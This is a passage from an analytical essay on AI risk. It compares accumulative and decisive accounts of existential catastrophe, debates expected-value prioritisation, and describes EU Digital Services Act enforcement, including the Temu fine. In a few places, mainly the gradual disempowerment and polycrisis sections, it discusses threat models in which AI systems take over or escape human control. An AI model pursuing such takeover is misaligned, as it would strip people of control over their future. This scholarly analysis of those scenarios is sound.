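Recovery may also change as the damage grows. If people respond more strongly as things get worse, restoring a fifth of all lost resilience each year, recovery reaches 5 points a year once 25 points are gone. This cancels the damage, so resilience settles at 75 and the shock never becomes fatal. But a weakened society might be worse at repairing itself. If it restores 3% of its remaining resilience each year, recovery falls from 3 points a year at the start to 1.8 when resilience is 60. Resilience then falls to 60 after about 16 years and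 to zero after about 31, even without a shock.

Kasirzadeh assumes that a society's capacity for self-correction declines. She acknowledges that researchers do not know how different feedback loops interact, and she leaves critical thresholds for later work to set. She calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis, but these would need realistic values for damage and recovery, which would still have to be measured.

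### Four neighbouring accounts

#### Many slightly damaging actions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers how new technology could destabilise civilisation. In what he calls a type-2b vulnerability, or "worse global warming", a great many people or firms each gain by doing something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. This could happen if someone invented a profitable process with disastrous global side effects that governments found hard to regulate. The Effective Altruism Forum's *civilizational vulnerabilities* contrasts this with type-2a, in which a state, for example, might have an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike.

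In Bostrom's account, the damage simply adds up. In the numerical example, the losses would continue until nothing was left, so a catastrophe could happen without an earlier loss of resilience or a final shock. Everyone might understand the problem and still have a reason to carry on, like the students who used TikTok while wishing it did not exist.

The threshold for "devastation" is also high. According to a reader's comment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper*, it means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, so a lasting decline in trust that killed nobody would not qualify. Bostrom thinks protecting a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. But Kasirzadeh counts mass surveillance among the harms that wear a society down, so his remedy could add to the harms she describes.

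#### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (a 2024 chapter first published as an article in 2018) that research on existential risk concentrates too much on spectacular events. They treat risk as the product of a hazard, such as an earthquake, a vulnerability that lets it do harm, such as weak buildings, and the exposure that brings the two into contact, such as a city's location on a fault line. Halving the vulnerability therefore reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard.

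They sort vulnerabilities partly by how people are responsible for them. Some come from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, and some from negligence, such as dependence on a few staple crops that one engineered disease could destroy. Others are intentional, as when an intelligence service keeps a software flaw secret to use against rivals later. They call slow collapses "boring" because past civilisations often declined gradually, and even a small external shock could bring down one that had become vulnerable.

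Liu and colleagues' account differs from Kasirzadeh's because the vulnerability need not come from AI or be increasing. Electricity grids that a solar storm could disable, for example, might have been equally fragile for decades. Liu and colleagues offer a way to look for weak points, whereas Kasirzadeh predicts that AI will create more of them. Liu and colleagues also accept that vulnerability hardly matters for enormous hazards, such as a physics experiment that made Earth uninhabitable. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report that took this approach for the UN disaster agency, examining hazards that could set off a global catastrophe if they met the right vulnerabilities and exposures.

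#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies therefore have to offer what people want, and governments that depend on taxing their citizens' work have a reason to listen to them.

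If AI systems do most of the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments depend less on people. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to firms that do not. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them even easier to replace. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less money and influence to back up those choices.

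Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich through investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot meet their basic needs.

In this account, the process can reach completion without any breakdown or shock, and the economy could grow faster than ever. In the numerical example, resilience might stay at 100, because a system can be very good at surviving without being good for the people in it. Measures of resilience would therefore not detect the problem.

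Researchers can easily conflate the two accounts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event. However, its example scenario draws on gradual disempowerment, with AI displacing workers until they cannot afford to live. A stronger electricity grid might prevent the critical event but would not help the displaced workers.

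#### Polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. On this account, the harms will make one another much worse, so their combined effect will be greater than the sum of their separate effects, and large enough to cause an existential catastrophe or to count as one.

The second claim is the main addition. Bales describes four ways some harms could leave society less able to deal with others. Inequality could cause political conflict and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in Britain's hospitals. Rich people could protect themselves and so lose interest in solving the problem. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

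Two harms can erode resilience together even if neither would alone, as a variation on the numerical example shows. Suppose that cyberattacks drain 2 points of resilience a year. Society copes, because recovery can restore up to 3. Now suppose that there are no cyberattacks, and that the only effect of disinformation is to halve the capacity for recovery to 1.5 points. Society still copes, because there is no damage to repair. If both happen together, resilience falls by half a point a year, yet a researcher who studied each harm separately would conclude that neither was a danger to society.

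The catastrophe in this account can be a small group with extreme power, a world that AI systems run badly without anyone in charge, or a hostile takeover by AI. Bales argues that a takeover that would fail today might succeed in a divided and exhausted society. This connects the two framings more directly than Kasirzadeh's scenario does, because it gives people who worry only about a decisive takeover a reason to care about disinformation.

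| Account | What builds up | Does it need a final shock? | What the catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Harms from many AI systems, which reduce resilience | Yes | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Bostrom, type-2b | Slight damage from many people's actions | No | Devastation of civilisation |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing has to, since old weaknesses count too | Yes, though it can be small | Extinction or lasting collapse |
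| Kulveit and colleagues | Dependence on AI in place of people | No | Permanent loss of human influence |
| Bales | Harms that worsen one another | No | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control or takeover |

### Whether societies would adapt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues that people notice harm and respond to it. He argues that their scenarios contain feedback that reinforces the danger but none that holds it back, and that society in them slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, they treat technology as the force that drives history and underestimate political movements, conflicts of interest and changes of mind. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose to walk through or not.

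Kulveit and colleagues consider why people might fail to stop the process. Voters could ask the state to protect human workers, but companies that profit from replacing those workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Bales would reply that the harms damage the very institutions that would have to respond. Both arguments explain how adaptation could fail, but they don't show that it usually would. Bales acknowledges that he concentrates on how things could go wrong. He also notes that interactions can help, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

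The financial crisis supports both sides. Central banks expanded stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe shock, but only after the crash.

Jedlička's alternative is that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. He compares this to a bank run, in which a false belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to take their livelihoods might start a political conflict before it had done so. Opposition to AI could therefore repair some of the damage or become the shock that a weakened society cannot survive.

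### Loose links and the danger of explaining everything

Kasirzadeh's scenario has many steps, and she gives no probability for any of them. Fake content has to ruin public debate, unemployment has to stay high, the cyberattack has to succeed on three continents, and governments have to fail to cooperate. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely, as it does in a detailed story of AI takeover. A defender can fairly reply that the scenario is only an illustration, and that different harms in a different order could lead to the same result. Estimating the risk would then require adding up the chances of all those other scenarios, which nobody has done.

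She considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful, and replies that its complexity makes it more realistic and encourages better monitoring. But a realistic model may still be unable to make predictions.

A related worry is that "accumulative" could cover any bad trend. Anyone could claim that a trend they dislike is wearing society down, and after a collapse a historian could list falling trust, rising debt and bad diets as causes, so the hypothesis would be impossible to test. To avoid this, a supporter has to show that a particular harm makes recovery from shocks slower or less complete. For example, researchers could compare how long similar towns take to restore normal life after similar floods, and check whether the towns where trust had fallen further took longer. This test could show that the claim is false, though it would be difficult to do well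 because poorer towns may have both less trust and worse drains.

The collapse also has to be unrecoverable to count as existential. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how a crisis in one region can quickly reach every other. The pandemic did spread disruption quickly, but most economies recovered from it, and the same connections allowed countries to share research and vaccines. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, which predicts a catastrophe from which humanity might recover. This version is easier to defend because it does not require the collapse to be permanent.

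### The part the final shock plays

The scenario for 2040 ends with a simultaneous cyberattack on the power grids of three continents. Such an attack would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the years of manipulation and surveillance before it may contribute little. The scenario also includes small laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, which under the catastrophic framing would be a sufficient danger without any accumulation. If a few extreme events cause most of the harm, the accumulative hypothesis is close to the decisive one.

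How much the slow harms matter depends on what the same shock would do to a society that had not suffered them. In the numerical example, the society would have survived without them, because the example assumes that the shock is survivable at a resilience of 100 and fatal at 60. If the shock were large enough to destroy even a healthy society, the slow harms would make no difference.

The case for the accumulative view is stronger when many different shocks could bring down a weakened society. Suppose the 2% annual chance consists of ten unrelated dangers of about 0.2% each, including a solar storm, a war and a financial crash. Preventing one of them would lower the chance of collapse in those 30 years only from 45% to about 42%, while keeping resilience above 60 would protect against all ten. Whether to prevent individual shocks or raise resilience depends on how many dangers there are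 and whether anyone knows how to raise resilience.

### Survival without a superintelligence

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies the distinction to the four ways humanity might survive AI in Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Survival Stories*. She objects that one of them, a technical plateau, would prevent only decisive catastrophes. Moderately capable AI could still endanger people if governments, banks and armies used it everywhere without suitable safeguards.

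Cappelen and colleagues' moderate estimate of the chance of destruction, 6.25%, assumes a 50% chance of a technical plateau. Vredenburgh argues that the calculation leaves out the risk that accumulated harms cause a collapse even with such a plateau. If that risk were 10%, for example, it would add half of 10%, or 5 percentage points, and raise the total to 11.25%. If it were 0.1%, the correction would hardly matter.

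The objection also applies to Cappelen and colleagues' view that an accident could alarm people enough to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh replies that when resilience declines slowly, there may be no such accident before the system fails. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually held less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small problems therefore did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked safe until it was close to failure. She recommends testing how well whole systems would withstand a shock, as central banks do with stress tests, and says that researchers still need to develop equivalent tests for AI.

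Governments could also act in advance under the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that one should avoid choices with a sufficient chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh doubts that this would help much, because the result depends on whether officials assess decisions separately or together. If a single new AI system adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, its benefits may seem well worth the risk. A thousand such systems would create a combined chance of about 9.5% if the risks were independent. The principle does not specify which assessment to use, and she expects short-sighted politicians to assess each decision separately, as they have with climate change.

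Waiting for an accident also raises a moral problem. A regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak so that a disaster would win support for a ban would be using the victims as a mere means to protect others. Cappelen and colleagues stop short of recommending this, but Vredenburgh's objection shows why a strategy that depends on accidents is hard to pursue deliberately.

### Harm that never ends in collapse

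If recovery keeps up with damage, or a fatal shock never comes, diffuse harms may simply make life worse for a long time. Under Bostrom's original 2002 classification of risks, such harm would not be existential, however many people it affected. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this treats planetary-scale historical violence as a lesser category of harm because humanity survived it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the field more broadly, arguing that because people disagree about moral questions, researchers should use a wider range of definitions and methods and make decisions through democratic deliberation.

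Some writers answer by widening the definition of existential catastrophe. Vredenburgh argues that a future in which AI systems took most resources and left people with very low well-being could be as bad as extinction. Kulveit and colleagues go further and would count humanity's loss of control over its future as an enormous loss even if people were rich and comfortable. These outcomes differ from a bad decade because they would be permanent. But a wider definition contains more value judgements and makes it easier to describe any lasting disappointment as an existential catastrophe.

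Supporters of the systemic framing can also argue that harms deserve attention even if they never lead to a catastrophe. A person with depression is ill whether or not society later collapses, and a court that can no longer establish the facts fails the people who come before it today. Such harms would be a reason to change a feed even if researchers found that resilience was not falling. Governments restricted smoking because it killed smokers and people around them, without needing evidence that it would cause society to collapse.

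## How each framing decides what matters most

A government that takes both kinds of danger seriously has to divide its money and its officials' time between them, so it needs some way to compare a disaster that may never happen with harm that is already happening. People who hold the catastrophic framing usually rely on expected value, while those who hold the systemic framing apply several standards that do not reduce to one number.

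### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £500 is worth £5, so it is a good buy at £4, although the buyer will almost certainly lose. Likewise, a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 500 people counts as five expected deaths.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, rates a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its severity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. Existential risks have the greatest scope and severity, so even a small probability makes them serious. He quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first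 war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild, whereas the second would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

Bostrom calculated that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) of those later lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million expected lives. He proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, though he accepts that there are other moral aims. Ord's view is more moderate. Cremer and Kemp explain that he also justifies spending on disasters that humanity would survive, because they could make an existential catastrophe more likely.

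### Likely harm, rights, fairness and institutions

Writers who use the systemic framing give most weight to harm that is certain or very likely. The legal scholar Ryan Calo responded to the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI by asking people to focus on privacy, bias, and environmental and social effects because these are "actually happening" (quoted in Sætra and Danaher, 2023, *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*).

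These writers also ask who bears the harm. Suppose one harm takes 17 hours of life from each of a billion people, and another takes 40 years from each of 50,000 people. Each takes about 2 million years of life in total, but many people would consider the second much worse, especially if the 50,000 were already poor. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies this concern to the catastrophic framing. It accepts that existential risks matter but objects that wealthy countries treat them as the most important, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in the global South.

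Rights limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the total benefit. If a welfare agency's software wrongly accuses 1,000 claimants of fraud, the agency wrongs them even if the money it saves pays for a hospital. Harms can also be judged by the damage they do to institutions, such as courts. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the campaign organisation AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but wants the debate to concentrate on who is accountable for AI systems.

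These standards do not always favour action on diffuse harm. Someone who thinks fairness means helping the worst-off first would rank a loss of 17 hours per person near the bottom.

### One comparison worked out

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes for a year. The first slightly lowers the chance of an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive, who would otherwise live another 40 years on average. The second prevents a loss of 0.002 life-years (about 17 hours) for each of a billion people. Health economists would count a 1% loss in quality of life over ten weeks as roughly the same amount.

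| Programme | Calculation | Life-years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the yearly chance of the event by 0.01 percentage points | 8 billion × 0.0001 × 40 | 32 million |
| Cut it by a hundredth of that amount | 8 billion × 0.000001 × 40 | 320,000 |
| Spare a billion people 0.002 life-years each | 1 billion × 0.002 | 2 million |

The first programme saves 800,000 lives in expectation, which makes it 16 times as valuable as preventing the diffuse harm. If its effect were a hundred times smaller, preventing the diffuse harm would be six times as valuable as the first programme. The two programmes are equally valuable when the first cuts the risk by about 0.0006 percentage points.

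Nobody can estimate such a small change in risk. An event with a yearly chance of 0.01% happens about once in 10,000 years, so no historical record could show whether a policy had lowered that chance by a sixteenth. The figure for diffuse harm is also uncertain, because researchers disagree so much about the size of platform effects. If each person lost a week instead of 17 hours, the break-even cut in risk would be about ten times larger. An official could therefore justify either ranking with numbers that nobody can refute.

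If the event also prevented Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the break-even cut would be about two ten-billionths of a percentage point, and almost any measure against extinction would seem to take priority. The result therefore depends more on whether to count those lives, and how many to expect, than on any other choice.

### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but he objects to how calculations about existential risk treat future lives.

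His first objection is that humanity faces the risk of extinction in every century. For all 10¹⁶ people to live, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of that requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who work on the subject put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. So Bostrom's seemingly tiny improvement would mean lowering the risk about 100,000-fold and keeping it there, which no single generation can arrange.

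The second objection is that removing one danger leaves the others in place. Suppose the total risk is 20% in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk would gain 20% of that, or one century of human life. If the risk were 1%, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would gain 1% of that, which is again one century. For ten billion people that is a trillion life-years, an enormous amount but a million times less than Bostrom's figure. In another version of the model, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the most anyone could gain at a 20% risk is five times the value of a single century.

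A fixed cut in risk, such as 0.01 percentage points, is therefore worth 20 times as much when the total risk is 1% as when it is 20%. So people who argue that humanity is in great danger may weaken the case for reducing that danger, because they also imply that the future they want to save is short.

Thorstad applied these two points to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level. The table gives the cost per life-year saved under two of their assumptions about that risk.

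| Calculation | Biological risk of 2% per century | Biological risk of 0.014% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate | $0.125 | $18 |
| With a total existential risk of 20% per century | $50 | $7,100 |
| Also counting only the risk reduced this century | $250 | $35,000 |

The best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. The programme easily beats them on the original estimate but not after both corrections. If the total risk were 1% per century instead of 20%, the last figure in the table would fall from $35,000 to $1,800.

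Thorstad's third objection is that Bostrom calculated how many people Earth could support, but birth rates in rich countries have been too low for decades to replace their populations. Demographers Thorstad cites project that if the world settles at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Counting 30 billion future people, each living 80 years, would make the catastrophe in the worked comparison about eight times as bad, not millions of times.

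Defenders of the calculation can answer that today's risk is unusually high but will soon fall and stay very low, perhaps because people learn to control dangerous technology. Surviving the next century would then secure a very long future. Thorstad acknowledges that this "time of perils" hypothesis would rescue the argument, but he doubts it, and its defenders have to explain why the risk would stay low for thousands of centuries. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There's a typo in the title of this post*, objects to the word "mistakes" because, in the commenter's view, Thorstad disputes assumptions about future risk and population but finds no error in the moral reasoning. The objection is fair, but those assumptions change the answer by several orders of magnitude.

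Even people who give great weight to the distant future disagree about what to prioritize. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok on the grounds that many other measures could do as much expected good for future generations as preventing a catastrophe. Thorstad's objections have little force against the first row of the worked comparison, which counts only people alive today.

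### Tiny probabilities and estimates nobody can check

When the possible loss is large enough, maximising expected value can mean giving up everything for a negligible chance of preventing it. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger tells Pascal that he is a wizard and will grant him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Bostrom's larger estimates of future lives, which include minds running on computers, lead to a similar result. Even with only a 1% chance that they are right, he calculates that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives.

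People who worry about AI often reply that the danger is not tiny. Carlsmith, for instance, came to put the risk from power-seeking AI above 10%. Cremer and Kemp say this reply avoids the problem because it depends on trusting such estimates and gives no guidance about risks that really are remote. They suggest that researchers set aside risks that fail a basic test of plausibility. But a fixed cut-off could exclude many small risks that add up to a large one, as in Vredenburgh's example of a thousand AI systems.

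Bostrom accepts that the usual estimates of total existential risk this century, between 10 and 20%, rely heavily on subjective judgement. Cremer and Kemp complain that putting such judgements into numbers makes them look scientific. Journalists repeatedly mistook Ord's well-known estimate of one in six for the chance of extinction, although it covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

Bostrom replies that a lack of evidence does not make something safe. If you cannot tell whether a cave has a hungry lion in it, you have a reason to stay out even if it turns out to be empty. He adds that when scientists calculate a very small risk, the calculation may be wrong. Suppose they put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about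 one in a million, a thousand times their estimate. This uncertainty is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it applies to nearly every new technology, so it does not help us decide which dangers deserve the most money.

### Whose values the catastrophic framing uses

Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential work on existential risk depends on the values of a small group. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the view that the best future has the greatest total well-being, and the belief that the distant future should dominate present decisions. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of people living fairly and sustainably without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, though few people would call it one. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted the broad family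 of theories that includes the view about total well-being.

They also point out that Open Philanthropy, founded by two billionaires, had given $196 million by December 2021 to work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned extinction. They fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to take emergency powers. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war was used to justify giving the president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack.

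Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which futures are good, and to put policy proposals before citizens' assemblies. They cite climate assemblies that recommended far-reaching measures as evidence that ordinary people take large dangers seriously.

A defender can grant much of this and still put extinction first. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that people with very different values would want to prevent it, and the deaths of 8 billion people would be terrible on nearly any moral view. A billionaire's support may influence which questions researchers study, but it does not make a claim false. Assemblies also leave out people who are not yet born. Citizens would have to decide how much weight to give them, a question that divides the philosophers.

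### Objections to the systemic framing

Critics of the systemic framing can object that it has no common unit. A regulator who can fund only one of two projects, reducing discrimination by hiring software or rebuilding trust in local news, has no single measure for comparing them. Defenders can reply that parliaments and courts routinely choose between unlike things, and that analysts can convert some harms, such as depression, into life-years. They can also argue that the hard choices are still there in the catastrophic framing, hidden in its unit, because anyone who adds up life-years has already decided that taking 17 hours from each of a billion people is as bad as taking 40 years from each of 50,000. Still, a regulator without a common unit can more easily favour whichever harm is in the news.

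A second weakness is that almost any trend can qualify as systemic, because Hacker and colleagues' criteria have no thresholds. A defender can insist that a trend meet the criterion of collective harm, but that would exclude some popular complaints, and perhaps some serious ones that are hard to measure.

The systemic framing also has no rule for when to stop. Under expected value, a government should stop spending on a risk once the next million pounds would do more good elsewhere. It is less clear when a feed has become safe enough. A regulator could set a target in advance, as governments do for air pollution, and review it as evidence improves. The catastrophic framing has a similar problem in practice. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the next small cut in risk beats almost every other use of the money, however low the risk already is. Under either framing, a government needs some outside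 limit, such as a fixed share of its budget.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Many critics of the catastrophic framing also argue that it takes attention away from harm happening now. Sætra and Danaher report the AI researcher Mark Riedl's view that money and attention for research are limited, so people have to choose their worries. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the headline of a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

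Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

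Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great the impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

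One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance, and was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

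The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But five headlines in a survey are a much weaker influence than years of news coverage, and the participants were members of a paid online panel in two countries. A person can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas money and lawmakers' time are limited, and the published test did not cover them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

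An increase in attention to catastrophes would not settle that question either. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to spend 20 hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and now spends 60, half of them on extinction. The share for present harms has dropped by half, but the hours have risen from 20 to 30. To show distraction, a researcher would have to estimate how the committee would have used its time without the talk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* raises a similar difficulty about investment. The release of ChatGPT could explain both the surge in AI investment and the growing concern about existential risk, so one need not have caused the other.

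The main claim that immediate and longer-term AI safety work do not compete for funding is old and comes from an interested party. The Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns on extreme risks, described money for them as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". A better test would follow individual donors and agencies over time to see whether they cut other AI grants when they began to fund work on catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope in 2026, which shows that experts also ration their attention, but not that fear of extinction was the reason.

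Some evidence suggests that the two concerns can help each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They report that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action. Campaigners trying to prevent extinction may therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

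### Working on both

Sætra and Danaher propose that the two camps use ordinary risk management, in which companies plan for likely small losses and unlikely large ones together. Each risk goes on a grid according to its likelihood and impact. As an illustration, they put human extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Managers can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. Effort should be proportional to the risk, and the responses should fit together. A chemical company, for instance, can prevent spills this year while planning to replace a process that uses too much carbon.

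The grid makes disagreements easier to see but does not resolve them. People would still argue about where extinction belongs on it, and the grid cannot show whether an unlikely disaster matters more than a certain small harm. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse to take part. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Such critics think that even discussing extinction as one risk among others means accepting an agenda that serves powerful companies.

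Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, require less agreement. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Two judges can agree that a search was illegal, for example, without sharing a theory of privacy. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible areas of overlap. Someone who fears discrimination and someone who fears loss of control over AI could both support independent audits.

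The worked comparison gives a further reason for such measures. If audits achieve half as much against each danger as the programme specialised in it, at the same cost, their value is the average of the two programmes' values. If the programme against catastrophe cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 32 million life-years and the audits save 17 million. If its effect is a hundred times smaller, it saves 320,000 and the audits save about 1.2 million. The audits always rank between the two programmes, which is valuable when nobody can tell how large the cut in risk would be. The agreement becomes harder to keep once auditors have limited days and must decide whether to look first for bias or for dangerous capabilities.

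## Remedies for diffuse harm: platform duties and public-health measures

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce the harm their services may do to society. It also makes them pay for outside audits, a measure that people in both camps could support. The DSA puts the systemic framing into law more fully than any other legislation. Other remedies include age limits for social media, international scientific panels and programmes that help institutions withstand failures.

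### Which companies and which risks

The DSA's strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which Article 33 defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The company in the opening example, whose feed has 50 million users, would qualify if they all lived in the EU. A forum where 20,000 people encourage one another to starve themselves would fall below the threshold, although it might do each member far more harm. A threshold based on reach fits Rose's prevention paradox. Online shops count too, including the Chinese marketplace Temu.

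Article 34 obliges these companies to assess "systemic risks". It does not define the term, but it lists four categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Illegal content, including illegal products | A marketplace recommends phone chargers that fail safety tests |
| Fundamental rights | Moderation software deletes lawful posts in one dialect more often than in others |
| Public debate, elections and public security | Fake accounts spread a false polling date |
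| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | An endless feed keeps teenagers awake at night |

Hacker and colleagues point out that the explanatory text for the fourth category mentions behavioural addiction. The third category has little such guidance, which they attribute to disagreement among EU governments about what platforms should do with political speech.

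Companies have to assess foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened. A regulator can therefore ask whether a company took a plausible danger seriously without first having to prove how much distress the company's feed causes. This avoids part of the dispute over social media's effects on teenagers.

### From assessment to fine

At least once a year, the company that runs the feed would have to study how its design might damage users' mental health. It would then have to reduce the risk with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The company would pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it had met its duties. It would publish its assessment and the audit report, but could leave out confidential information. Regulators could demand its data, and vetted researchers could apply for data to study systemic risks.

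The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises compliance with these duties. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and may later issue preliminary findings setting out its case against the company. The company can read the file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission may then accept binding commitments and close the case without a fine, as it did on several matters with the marketplace AliExpress in June 2025. Otherwise it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

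Temu went through this whole procedure. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and greatly underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. Testers for the Commission bought products as ordinary customers, and a very high percentage of the chargers they chose failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Temu also failed to consider whether its recommendations and the influencers it pays made illegal goods spread further.

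The fine was the largest under the DSA so far (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*). The previous record was a €120 million fine on X in December 2025 for transparency failures. Temu called its fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's action plan (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*). Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its own platform and "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, and it has four months to produce an interim assessment.

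The Commission can check fairly easily whether the Temu decision has worked by having testers buy chargers again and seeing whether fewer fail. There is no comparable laboratory test for a feed, so the cases against TikTok and Meta depend much more on judgement.

### The cases against infinite scroll

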